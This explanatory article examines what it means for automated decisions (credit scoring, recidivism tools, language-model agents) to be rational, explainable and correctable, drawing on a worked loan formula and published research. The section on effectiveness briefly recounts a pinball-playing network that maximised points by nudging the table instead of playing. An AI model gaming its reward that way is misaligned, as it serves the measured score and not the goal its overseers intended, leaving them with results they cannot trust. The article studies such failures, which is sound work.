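# Requiring AI decisions to be explainable and correctable

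## The four demands and the systems they are made of

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about people or strongly influence the people who do. Lenders use them to grant or refuse credit, employers to screen job applications, public agencies to determine who qualifies for benefits, and hospitals to support diagnoses. A *decision* here is any output that determines or strongly influences what happens to someone or something, such as a refusal, a diagnosis or an action the software takes. The people subject to these decisions, along with courts, regulators and AI researchers, make four demands of these systems: rational decisions, explainable decisions, explainable errors and correctable errors.

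The demands predate decision-making software. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness and machine learning, points out that bureaucracies traditionally made many of these high-stakes decisions, often with procedural protections meant to ensure that officials used relevant information, decided transparently, and left room for challenge and correction. A program that takes over the officials' work can easily omit these protections.

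### One refused loan

An imaginary lender gives each applicant points. Everyone starts with 40. The lender adds yearly income in thousands of euros, subtracts debt in thousands of euros, and takes off 10 for each missed payment:

points = 40 + income − debt − 10 × missed payments

An applicant needs 60 points. One applicant earns €35,000 a year, owes €5,000 and has two missed payments on record. The applicant's score is 40 + 35 − 5 − 20 = 50, so the lender refuses the loan.

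The formula is a *model*, meaning a rule that turns inputs into an output. Income, debt and missed payments are its *features*. The applicant's 50 is a *score*, and the 60 is a *threshold*, the cut-off the lender uses to turn a score into a yes or a no. The fixed numbers inside the formula are its *parameters*: the 40 that everyone gets, the 10 for each missed payment, and the weights of +1 for each thousand of income and −1 for each thousand of debt. The decision depends on the threshold as well as the score, so if the lender lowered the threshold to 50, this applicant would get the loan with the same score from the same model.

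Applied to the lender, the four demands come to this:

- A decision is rational if the lender applies its rule consistently and the rule uses information that bears on the lender's purpose, which is to get its money back.
- A decision is explainable if someone can give a true account of what produced it, in terms that the person asking can follow.
- An error is explainable if someone can find out what made the output wrong.
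- An error is correctable if someone can reverse the wrong decision or repair its effects, and can also stop the system from repeating the error.

An *error* is an output that is wrong by a stated standard, so the same output can be an error by one standard and not by another. Suppose another applicant has the same income and debt but no missed payments, scores 70 and gets the loan, then loses their job and stops paying. The approval was an error judged by the outcome, but it was correct by the lender's specification because 70 is above the threshold of 60. A third standard is a legal or moral norm, which a decision can violate even when it follows the specification exactly.

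### How the demands come apart

A decision can be easy to explain and still lack any good reason. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach can apply the rule to everyone and tell each rejected runner why they are out, but choosing runners this way doesn't help the team win. A lender could likewise explain that it took 10 points off an applicant's score for wearing red shoes, but it would have no good reason for doing so.

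For the reverse case, suppose the lender replaces its formula with a model that combines several hundred features in ways nobody at the firm can trace, but that separates people who repay from people who do not more accurately than the formula. The lender has a reason to use the model, and refusing a low-scoring applicant serves its purpose, but nobody can tell the applicant why they were refused. This decision is rational on the working definition above, though some would deny that it is rational at all.

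Suppose one of the applicant's two missed payments never happened. With one missed payment the score is 60, and the lender should have approved the loan. The lender can explain the refusal: the record showed two missed payments, and the resulting score of 50 was below the required 60. But if the lender bought the record from a credit bureau that doesn't keep track of its sources, nobody may ever find out whether the false entry arose because a clerk mistyped a customer number or confused two people with the same name. The lender can still delete the entry, recalculate the score and grant the loan. It has then corrected an error that it cannot explain, and it will go on refusing other applicants whose records contain the same fault.

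An explained error can also stay uncorrected. The bureau might trace the false entry within a minute, but the lender's software may have no way to reopen a closed application, or the seller of the flat may already have signed with another buyer. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) draw a more general distinction in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, between being able to tell whether a system has some property, such as fairness, and the system having it. Explanations help people tell whether the property is present, but someone may have to redesign the system to give it that property.

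### A real points system

The German credit bureau SCHUFA has a much larger system that resembles the loan formula. SCHUFA says its new score, which runs from 100 to 999, is the sum of points for twelve criteria and that consumers can recalculate it themselves. According to PwC Legal, the twelve criteria replaced roughly 250 data points. A person with no payment disruption on record gets 264 points for that criterion, while a person who has just settled one gets 100. SCHUFA calls this the world's first completely transparent credit score.

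German consumer advice centres collected complaints about the new SCHUFA score between March and May 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published by their federation, vzbv, gives examples that together cover all four demands. One person asked what their flat had to do with their finances, which is a question about rationality. Another could not find out which factors had changed their score or how to improve it. A third disputed the recorded age of their address. SCHUFA offered to correct it only against a registration certificate that cost money, and did not say where the entry had come from, so this complaint was about both explaining an error and correcting it. These are selected, striking cases, and vzbv draws no conclusion from them about how common such problems are. They do make it plausible that points anyone can add up are of limited use to a person who cannot find out why their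 own entry says what it does.

In the SCHUFA case, the score and the decision also come from different organisations. The bureau calculates the score, and a bank uses it alongside other data to make the decision. A refused customer who asks why may need answers from both, because neither has the whole explanation.

### Rules that people write

The oldest kind of automated decision system applies rules that people worked out in advance. Someone sets the policy, a programmer turns it into code, and the software applies it to each case in the same way. Examples include the loan formula, a program that rejects job applicants who lack a required qualification, and one that checks benefit claims against existing rules.

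Reading the rule and the applicant's data is usually enough to explain such a decision, unless the operator keeps the rule secret. People call a model a *black box* either because it is secret or because it is too complex to follow. A lender that hides a one-line formula could end the secrecy by publishing it, but publishing a model that is too complex to follow would not help most readers understand it.

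*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes several ways written rules still go wrong. The programmer may mistranslate the policy. If the policy is vague, the programmer has to fill the gap and in effect makes policy. The software may contain faults. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over some twenty years because of a flawed computer system. And a program can use only the information it has a field for. In one assessment for state-paid care, an assessor had to record whether the person had any foot problems, and entered that there were none because the person was an amputee. A caseworker with discretion would have seen at once that this answer defeated the purpose of the question.

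### Models trained on tables of past cases

The next kind of system gets its parameters from data on past cases, through a process called *training*. The lender prepares a table with one row for each former borrower and columns for income, debt, missed payments and whether the person repaid. One common method starts with arbitrary parameters. A program calculates a score for every row, measures how far the scores are from the recorded results, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the gap. It repeats these steps until further shifts bring no improvement. The lender then uses the model to score new applicants. A person usually still chooses the threshold, weighing the good customers the lender would turn away against the loans that would go bad.

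Training could in principle arrive at exactly 40, +1, −1 and −10. The applicant would again score 50, and the arithmetic behind the refusal would be identical, but the reason a missed payment counts for 10 points would be different. Somebody at the lender chose the 10 in the handwritten formula and can be asked to defend it. The trained model uses 10 because that number best fitted past borrowers, so anyone disputing it has to challenge the table or the choice of what to predict.

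That choice, the *target*, needs care. If the last column records repayment, the model predicts repayment, although the table can't show whether people the lender turned away would have repaid. If the last column records loan officers' decisions, the model learns to imitate the officers and counts as accurate even when it repeats their mistakes. A model may also imitate people successfully for poor reasons. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that a model that marks essays by the sophistication of their vocabulary can come fairly close to teachers' grades without checking whether the argument is coherent.

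A trained model with four parameters is *interpretable* because a person can read it as easily as a handwritten rule. Many trained models are far larger. In a *neural network*, layers of simple calculations feed into one another, so the effect of a missed payment may depend on income, debt and everything else in the file. In a 2018 article in Communications of the ACM, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, compared how such a network recognises a cat to a "gut instinct". People can mention pointy ears and a tail afterwards, he said, but that does not explain how they recognised the cat.

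*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that people who use an opaque system can still explain their decisions, provided the system supports their decision-making rather than largely replacing it and leaving them to check its outputs. The lender could use a neural network to choose which applicants' payslips to check twice, and then decide every application by the points formula. The applicant with 50 points would have a complete explanation of the refusal, though perhaps none of why someone checked their payslips twice.

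### Language models and agents

A *language model* is also a trained model, but it learns from text instead of a table of cases. First, a program feeds it large quantities of text and adjusts its parameters, often many billions of them, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers then usually train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions. To produce text, the model calculates a score for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software then adds one of the likely ones to the text and repeats the process.

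A lender could give such a model the applicant's file and a paragraph on lending policy, and get back the word "refuse" with a few sentences of reasons. The scores inside the model rank pieces of text, and no fixed number such as 60 separates good applicants from bad ones unless the lender puts one into the instructions. The software often picks among the likely pieces partly at random, so the same file can produce a refusal one day and an approval the next. Some models also write intermediate text before the answer, called a *chain of thought*. The same process produces the reasons, the intermediate text and the verdict, so the reasons and intermediate text may or may not be a *faithful* explanation, one that correctly describes what produced the verdict.

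*Agents* also take actions. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes them as systems that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. In an agent built on a language model, some of the text the model produces is a command, such as to run a search or send an email. Other software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A lender's agent might open an application, request a credit record, ask the applicant for a payslip and send a refusal. If it requested the wrong person's record at the second step, the refusal will be wrong even if every later step is reasonable. Anyone explaining the error has to go back through the steps, and changing the model afterward won't undo the refusal already sent.

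### Who asks, and for what

Langer and colleagues distinguish five groups with an interest in explanations: users, developers, affected parties, regulators, and deployers, who decide where a system is used. In the loan example, users and deployers are both part of the lender, so four groups are enough.

| Who asks | In the loan example | What they need the answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | The applicant | To dispute the refusal, or to do better next time |
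| Operator | The lender and its loan officers | To judge when to rely on a score and when to overrule it |
| Developer | Whoever builds and maintains the model | To find faults and repair them |
| Regulator | The authority that supervises lenders | To check the lender's conduct and establish who is responsible for a failure |

The applicant needs different information to contest the decision than to seek recourse, two purposes that *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists. *Contesting* means arguing that the decision was wrong and should change, so the applicant needs to see the record with its two missed payments. *Recourse* means what people can change about their own situation to get a different decision next time, so the applicant needs the parameters, which would show, for instance, that paying off the whole €5,000 debt would raise the score only to 55. An appeal form alone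 serves neither purpose. In The Irish Times' *Computer says no* (2025), a writer describes appealing against a restriction on a Google account. The reply rejected the appeal without giving reasons and invited another. After several more rounds, the writer gave up.

Within the operator, the explanation a person needs depends on their role in the process. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must approve each output before it takes effect, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can stop it. A loan officer who approves each refusal needs the reasons for that refusal, while a supervisor monitoring thousands of them needs signs that the model as a whole has started to go wrong. The developer wants more technical detail than either, down to the rows of training data that produced a bad parameter.

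Regulators need evidence that outlasts the decision. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, compared this evidence in Communications of the ACM to an aircraft's flight recorder, which leaves a detailed trail that an agency can use to analyse a failure, assign penalties and require changes. Financial supervisors also have a more immediate concern. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) says they are unlikely to trust a model's results if nobody can understand them.

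One explanation will rarely suit all of these people, and what helps one group can harm another. Langer and colleagues mention a candidate who asks why they scored badly on a recruitment test. A full answer could let later candidates game the test and make it useless to the employer. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a conflict between the formal documentation that regulators and auditors may require and the simplicity that end users want. The lender would soon face this conflict, because "You had 50 points and needed 60" is a clear answer for the applicant but doesn't let an auditor judge whether 60 was a sensible threshold.

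## When a machine's decision counts as rational

Under the working definition, a rational decision is consistent and uses relevant information. In practice, people who call a decision irrational may be making any of four complaints, and some of these can apply to a decision without the others.

- A decision is *coherent* if it does not contradict the system's other decisions.
- It is *effective* if deciding this way serves the stated goal.
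- It rests on *relevant reasons* if whatever moved the output has a real connection to the question, one that will still hold in the next case.
- It is *arbitrary* if it turns on a choice that nobody had a reason to make one way and not the other.

### Coherent decisions and effective ones

The loan formula is coherent because two applicants with the same three numbers get the same score, and an extra missed payment never raises anyone's score. A large trained model can give identical applicants the same score but still score someone higher for missing a third payment. This may happen if only a few past borrowers missed three payments and most of them happened to repay.

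Developers can design a risk model so that a new adverse entry cannot lower anyone's score and progress in rehabilitation cannot raise it. Prisons in Catalonia have used a program called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will return to prison after release. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) trained possible replacements for it that meet this condition. They coded every feature so that a higher value meant more risk, and allowed only weights of zero or more.

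Language models can fail even the simpler test, because the same facts may produce different verdicts when worded differently. A lender can check for this by writing ten versions of one applicant's file, some listing debt before income and others the reverse. All ten must state the same facts, and it is easy to change them by accident, as when "missed two payments" becomes "paid late twice and never caught up". Suppose ten sound versions produce eight refusals and two approvals. Of the 45 possible pairs, 16 contain one refusal and one approval, so two versions picked at random agree only 64% of the time. The lender should also run a single version ten times, to separate the effect of the wording from the randomness in how the software picks words.

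Coherence is easy to achieve, though, and even the coach with the sneaker rule has it. Effectiveness is harder to judge because it depends on how someone has stated the goal. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that learned to play the video game Pinball from its score. The network moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball ran back and forth over the switch indefinitely. This is an excellent strategy if the goal is points, but on a real pinball machine a few strong shoves would trigger the tilt mechanism and end the player's turn.

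How people count successes also matters. Of the 1,881 people in Singh and Castillo's test data, all released in 2019, 29% went back to prison within five years. The RisCanvi model now in use classified 71.5% of them correctly, but it missed 84% of the people who did return. A rule that predicted nobody would return would have been right about 71% of the time.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

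Around 1900 a horse called Hans became famous for seeming to count, but he was reading the faces of his questioners. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he could not answer when he couldn't see them. Researchers now use the name "Clever Hans" for models that get the right answers from a cue nobody meant them to use.

The best-known case also involves horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers, a neural network and one using an older technique, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did well on test photographs of horses. The researchers then divided each model's output among the pixels of the picture to map the areas that counted most. The neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs carried a tag naming their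 source.

About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The organisers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither they nor the competitors noticed the tags for many years.

A map of pixels only suggests what a model relies on, so the researchers also tested this by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the older classifier's output for "horse" fell considerably, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

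The neural network was not sound either. When the researchers grouped its maps automatically, they found that for aeroplanes the network relied partly on the strips of filler that software adds to make a picture square. These strips were mostly plain blue around aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this reliance when they looked through maps for all twenty kinds of object by hand.

Accuracy scores could not have revealed the reliance on the tag, because the test photographs came from the same source and had the same tags. Relying on the tag worked within that collection because it did go with horses. It was still a bad reason to identify a horse, because the link came from how someone had gathered the pictures and would not hold elsewhere.

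Other cues are harder to judge. The older classifier also used wooden hurdles as a sign of a horse. Hurdles often appear with horses outside the collection too, and a person looking at a blurred photograph might use the same cue, but a classifier that depends on it will miss a horse standing in a field without hurdles. Similarly, a lender might find that people who apply at three in the morning repay less often. Whether that is a relevant reason to refuse someone depends on why the pattern exists and whether it will last, and the table of past borrowers doesn't show either.

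### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose the lender trains its model twice, on slightly different samples of past borrowers. The first version takes off 10 points for each missed payment and the second takes off 5, but they predict repayment equally well. The applicant with two missed payments scores 50 on the first and 40 + 35 − 5 − 10 = 60 on the second, so whether they get the loan depends on which version the lender happened to install. This is an example of *predictive multiplicity*, in which models with about the same overall accuracy give different predictions for the same person.

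Two equally accurate models can disagree about many people. For example, two models might each make yes-or-no decisions on 100 applicants and get 10 wrong. They disagree whenever one is wrong and the other is right. If both are wrong about the same 10 applicants, they agree on everybody. If they share four errors, each has six of its own, so they disagree about 12 applicants. If they share no errors, they disagree about 20.

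Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) proved in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that the share of people on whom the most accurate model and another model disagree can be at most twice the best model's error rate, plus whatever extra error one tolerates in the other model. Good models can therefore disagree about more people when the outcome is harder to predict.

They then measured how much disagreement occurs in practice, using eight datasets on whether people in the US justice system were arrested again or failed to appear in court. For each dataset, they found the most accurate model of the same type as the loan formula, a weighted sum with a threshold. They also used an exact search to cover every rival of that type whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. In one dataset, drawn from records of people scored by the commercial risk tool COMPAS, switching to a single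 rival could change 17% of the predictions, compared with a theoretical limit of about 66%. But different rivals change different people's predictions, and for 44% of people at least one rival gave a different prediction from the best model. Across the eight datasets, that share ranged from 4% to 53%.

These are worst cases, since the search went looking for disagreement. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied what ordinary retraining does. They drew 101 training sets at random from the same data, trained a model on each, and calculated for every person how often two of the models agree. If B₀ of the B models answer no and B₁ answer yes, the share of agreeing pairs is

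self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ ÷ (B × (B − 1))

This is the calculation used above for the ten loan files. It gives 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. On the COMPAS data, using models that each combine the votes of many decision trees, about half of the people scored below 0.7. Nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5, so their predictions were little better than a coin toss. On another standard dataset, most people scored above 0.9, so the problem depends heavily on the data.

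Cooper and colleagues propose that the system should give no prediction when self-consistency is low. With a cut-off of 0.75, that would leave almost half of the COMPAS cases undecided. This loses fewer correct predictions than it might seem, because many of the withheld predictions would have been wrong. On the second dataset, the error rate was close to 40% among withheld cases and 8% among the rest. Someone still has to decide the withheld cases, and a tired official may not be more consistent. Agreement among the models also doesn't prove that a prediction is accurate, since all 101 can make the same mistake.

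Newer measurements are less alarming. Singh and Castillo collected 78 models for RisCanvi with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people, even though their weights differed widely. The disagreements clustered near the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as never rewarding an adverse entry, may have excluded the more erratic models.

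Their 78 models are only those that the search happened to keep, however. When Marx and colleagues tried a similar shortcut on the COMPAS data, generating 1,100 models by varying a few training settings, they found conflicting predictions for 10% of people, where the exact search found 44%. The 91% is therefore good evidence about models a developer is likely to end up with, and weaker evidence about all the models that would have been just as defensible. (The abundance of good models also gives developers a reason to look for a simple one among them.)

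When the models disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo recommend using the lowest risk score any of them gives. This is still one rule applied to everyone, so it is coherent, and it resolves doubt in the prisoner's favour. Compared with their single models, it cut the share of non-returning people who were wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of returning people who were missed from 17% to 31%.

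If a person makes the final decision, an arbitrary score need not make it arbitrary. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They trained one model on a single year of past admissions and another on two years. The models performed about equally well, yet they placed 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw one model's score for each applicant, chosen at random. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

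That result is reassuring, with two reservations. First, the margin of error allows for an effect of up to roughly one percentage point, which would be sizeable given that only about 4% of these applicants got in. Second, the officers read whole applications, including essays and recommendation letters, so the score was one item among many. A lender that refuses everyone below 60 rejects applicants on the arbitrary score alone.

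### Whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs anyone

Some philosophers argue that an arbitrary refusal does not in itself wrong the applicant, at least when it comes from a single private lender or employer. They consider three meanings of "arbitrary". If it means unpredictable, applicants have a grievance only when the lender promised certain criteria or led people to rely on them, and then the wrong is the broken promise. If it means unconstrained by rules, the complaint fails because a model is a rule. The most plausible remaining meaning is that the method serves the lender's own aims badly. But a lender that turns away good customers mainly harms its own business, and it owes applicants no duty to pursue its profits efficiently. Refusing people because of their race wrongs them even if it is profitable, so the wrong there isn't arbitrariness.

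The same philosophers think scale matters. If one lender uses the version that takes off 10 points, the applicant with two missed payments can apply to another. If every lender uses it, the applicant cannot borrow at all, and an exclusion that serious needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. The philosophers favour having lenders draw at random from a set of equally good models, so that the same people do not lose every time.

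One reply is that a decision can follow a rule and still be arbitrary. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on the subject, locates the arbitrariness in the choice of model. The lender applies its rule consistently, but nothing in its evidence favoured that rule over the one that would have approved the loan. Cooper and colleagues argue that when retrained models split evenly on a person's case, training doesn't provide enough confidence to justify either outcome. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) goes further and counts predictive multiplicity, along with false data about the person, among the kinds of evidence that can be enough to reverse a decision.

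Reversing decisions on that ground would need a limit. If one model with a different prediction were enough, a large part of the 44% in the COMPAS data could demand a new outcome. An even split among many models is a much better reason to reverse a decision than a single conflicting prediction found by an exhaustive search.

The argument that arbitrariness wrongs nobody is persuasive for a lender with competitors. It does not apply to prisons, courts or benefit offices, which have no private aims to pursue badly and no competitors people can turn to instead. Spanish prison law requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour as release approaches, and Singh and Castillo argue that a law that admits doubt gives a reason to resolve it in the prisoner's favour. They also point out that people tend to dislike having such matters settled at random, which counts against the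 philosophers' remedy of randomising decisions where the stakes are highest.

### Decisions without steps

On a stricter view, a decision is rational only if it comes from a chain of logical steps short enough for a person to follow, and explaining the decision means stating those steps. Neural networks do not decide rationally by this standard because, although every operation in them is exact, no group of operations corresponds to a step such as "this applicant missed two payments, so the risk is too high".

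People often fail this standard too. When psychologists asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of nylon stockings, the shoppers explained their choices by colour, texture or feel. In Israeli parole hearings, judges granted about 65% of requests just after a food break and almost none just before the next. Hunger may not be the main cause, since the cases did not come up in random order, but a judge would be unlikely to give the time since lunch as a reason for a ruling.

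The comparison with people shows that the strict standard would disqualify much human judgment, but not that neural networks decide well. Steps that people can follow also guarantee less than the strict view implies, because even the deduction for red shoes would qualify. The horse classifiers point to a more useful test. Nobody could follow either one step by step, but cutting out one small tag showed which one depended on it.

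In practice, a model's mistake is still harder to contain than a judge's. A model that relies on the wrong factor does so in every case, and rerunning a case will usually reproduce the mistake. When a judge has a bad hour, only the cases heard in that hour are affected, and other judges can hear the appeals.

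## What counts as an explanation, and whether people are owed one

An explanation of a decision describes what produced it, such as the two missed payments that left the loan applicant short of 60 points. People often ask for an explanation when they want something slightly different, so it helps to distinguish explanations from three related ideas.

- A *justification* gives grounds for accepting the decision. The lender might argue that people who have missed payments repay less often, and that it may protect its money.
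- *Transparency* means access to the workings. The lender provides it by disclosing the formula, the threshold and the applicant's record.
- *Interpretability*, being simple enough to read, belongs to the form of the model. The loan formula would still be interpretable if the lender kept it in a safe.

Explanation and justification are easy to confuse. A coach who picks runners by the colour of their sneakers can explain every choice but justify none of them. Philosophers distinguish between *motivating reasons*, the considerations that moved someone to act, and *normative reasons*, the considerations that count in favour of the act. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a man who suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it, which saves him a trip to the doctor. His motive explains the donation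 but doesn't justify it, because he could have had the test without putting other patients at risk.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) adopts a distinction between three levels of transparency: knowing the rule that links inputs to outputs, knowing how the code carries out that rule, and knowing how the program produced a particular output from a particular set of data. An applicant mostly needs the rule. A developer looking for a rounding bug needs the code, and an investigator who suspects that the program opened the wrong file needs a record of that run.

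### Kinds of explanation, and three tests

A *local* explanation covers one decision, and a *global* explanation covers how the model treats everyone. With the loan formula the difference hardly matters, since a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by 10 points. But suppose the lender replaced the flat deduction for debt with a curved one, debt² ÷ 10, with debt in thousands of euros. Another thousand of debt would lower the score by about 1 point for someone who owes €5,000 and by about 4 for someone who owes €20,000. "Each extra thousand lowers your score by a point" would be a good local explanation for the first person and badly wrong for the second. Babic and colleagues describe this geometrically, as a straight line that can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere.

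A *causal* explanation names what brought the decision about. According to Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the most widely accepted way to explain an event is to find what made a difference to it, meaning a factor without which it would not have happened. By that test, the missed payments made a difference to the refusal, because without them the score would have been 70. Without the €5,000 debt, the score would have been only 55, so the debt made no difference to the refusal. The debt still lowered the score, so a full account would include it.

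A *contrastive* explanation is a reason why one thing happened rather than another, and it depends on the comparison. Suppose two neighbours, who each have the same €5,000 debt as the applicant, score 60 and get loans. The first has the applicant's income but only one missed payment. The second has two missed payments, like the applicant, but earns €45,000. The applicant was refused because of the extra missed payment when compared with the first neighbour and because of income when compared with the second, and both explanations are true.

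Identifying a factor that made a difference to a decision may not be enough to explain it. Taylor gives the example of a mortgage application that fails because the applicant has no long loan history. The lender may use loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or only because it goes along with being well off. Loan history made the difference in either case, but someone judging whether the system is fair needs to know why the lender used it.

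All of these explanations should be *faithful* to what produced the output, *complete* (leaving out nothing that affected the output), and *comprehensible* to the person asking.

| What the lender tells the applicant | Faithful? | Complete? | Comprehensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You missed two payments, which cost you 20 points" | Yes | No, it omits income, debt and the threshold | Yes |
| "We refuse everyone with two missed payments" | No, the neighbour who earns €45,000 got a loan | No | Yes |
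| The formula, the threshold and the applicant's record | Yes | Yes, for this decision | Yes, with three features |

The formula passes every test only because it is so short. If the lender used several hundred features, a complete explanation would be unreadable. A readable one would have to leave out features or replace the real rule with a simpler one, and either can do harm. An applicant who believed the false rule about missed payments might wait years for the record to clear, when a raise of €10,000 would have been enough.

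A complete explanation also has no natural stopping point, since the applicant can go on to ask why a missed payment lowers the score by 10 points and why the threshold is 60. Where to stop depends on who is asking. In another of Taylor's examples, someone steals a car. An engineer may want to know how the window broke, while a friend of the thief wants to know why the thief did it.

### The case for a right

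In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its schoolteachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its developer kept it proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. One of their colleagues, Sarah Bax, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. Vredenburgh compares the teachers to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who goes to his execution without learning what he is supposed to have done. From such cases she builds an argument with three premises:

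1. People have a weighty interest in being able to act on their own behalf within institutions they cannot avoid.
2. To do that, they need to know the institution's rules and why it applied them as it did, and no other kind of information protects them as well.
3. Providing these explanations comes at a tolerable cost, one that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.

If all three hold, people have a right to explanations, and the institution must provide them whether or not it wants to.

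### Acting on one's own behalf

Vredenburgh calls the interest *informed self-advocacy*. It covers having some say in the rules, planning one's life to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for their mistakes. She argues that it becomes weighty where some people have authority over others who have no real option to leave, as with courts, welfare offices and lenders that control access to things people can hardly do without. Punishment, for instance, is legitimate only if people had the chance to learn the rules and avoid it.

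Critics object that requiring algorithms to explain their decisions sets a double standard. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes the worry as one about demanding far more of algorithms than people expect of service industries, public policy or even good science, and links it to a 2019 paper by Zerilli and colleagues. Human decisions are opaque too. People's stated reasons may have little to do with their choices, as with the shoppers who praised the colour of identical stockings. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) likewise argues that there is no good reason to ask for more justification of automated decisions than of comparable decisions in science policy.

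This is a good objection to anyone who demands explanations only from machines. It is much weaker against Vredenburgh's premise, because she applies it to every opaque bureaucracy, including the human court that tries Josef K. She asks officials to state the rule and explain why it is suitable to apply, not to describe what went on in their heads, and the lender would have to do the same. To defeat the premise, critics would need to show that human officials don't owe people even that much explanation.

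An unreliable explanation is also different from none. *Accuracy is not all you need!* points out that when people explain their decisions imperfectly, others can still examine the reasons given and disagree with them.

### Whether anything else would do

Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest mark, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. His father had little evidence and no explanation, so the case looks like a counterexample to the claim that people need explanations.

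Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that they lost a job because of a poor credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that it is a doubtful one. They can challenge its use only if somebody tells them why it is supposed to matter. She calls this a *normative* explanation, and people also need it to comment on proposed rules. To plan ahead, they need causal explanations too, which in the case of loans she takes to be general facts about what leads people to repay, combined with the lender's rule. She doesn't require a history of how the lender reached each refusal.

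Karlan and Kugelberg deny that people need even this much. They argue that in most cases a right to explanation is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of achieving its aim. The example of the applicant with a false missed payment partly supports them, because the applicant would find the error by looking at the record and would not need the formula. But the record alone doesn't show whether correcting it would change the decision. For someone with the same debt and the same false entry who earns €25,000, a correction would raise the score from 40 points to 50, which is still too low to get the loan.

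Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. It is hard to establish that these cases are rare, because wherever institutions give no explanations, nobody will find the mistakes and count them.

Taylor disputes the same premise on different grounds, arguing that the explanations people need may not exist. In a complex model, it may be impossible to tell which factors changed the outcome. Sometimes people want the reasons behind a decision, but a machine doesn't have reasons. She compares asking for them to asking a cloud to explain why it rained on you.

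How hard it is to find what made the difference depends on the model, and is partly a technical question. Huang and Grote note that a developer can compute which changed inputs would have reversed a decision with little computation and without looking inside the model, though they are pessimistic about how much this helps people contest decisions. The cloud comparison is less convincing, because nobody chose to make the cloud rain, whereas somebody at the lender chose to predict repayment, to use missed payments and to set the threshold at 60. Taylor grants that a system may have reasons by proxy in this way, but says that companies often hide those reasons too. That is true, but a right to explanation could force companies to disclose them.

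### What explanations cost

The premise about cost is the most open to objection. An explanation has to be both true and usable, which may be hard to achieve for a complicated system. A detailed account will be useless to most people, a simple one may be false, and one tailored to each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh answers that institutions owe people a high-level description of the rules and free help from someone who understands them.

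She gives the example of an Australian government program that looked for people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned nothing. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could dispute their debt notices without knowing how the program had handled their own file. Indiana's automation of welfare decisions illustrates the need for free help. Applicants received letters refusing them for "failure to cooperate", and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form lacked a signature.

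But the Australian rule was simple, and a high-level description of a very complex model may be only roughly true. Vredenburgh accepts rough descriptions for decisions about some benefits. When the stakes are high and a decision distributes harms or entitlements, she would forbid opaque systems that leave people no way to learn how to comply. She treats credit as an entitlement, so the lender whose model uses several hundred untraceable features might have to give it up.

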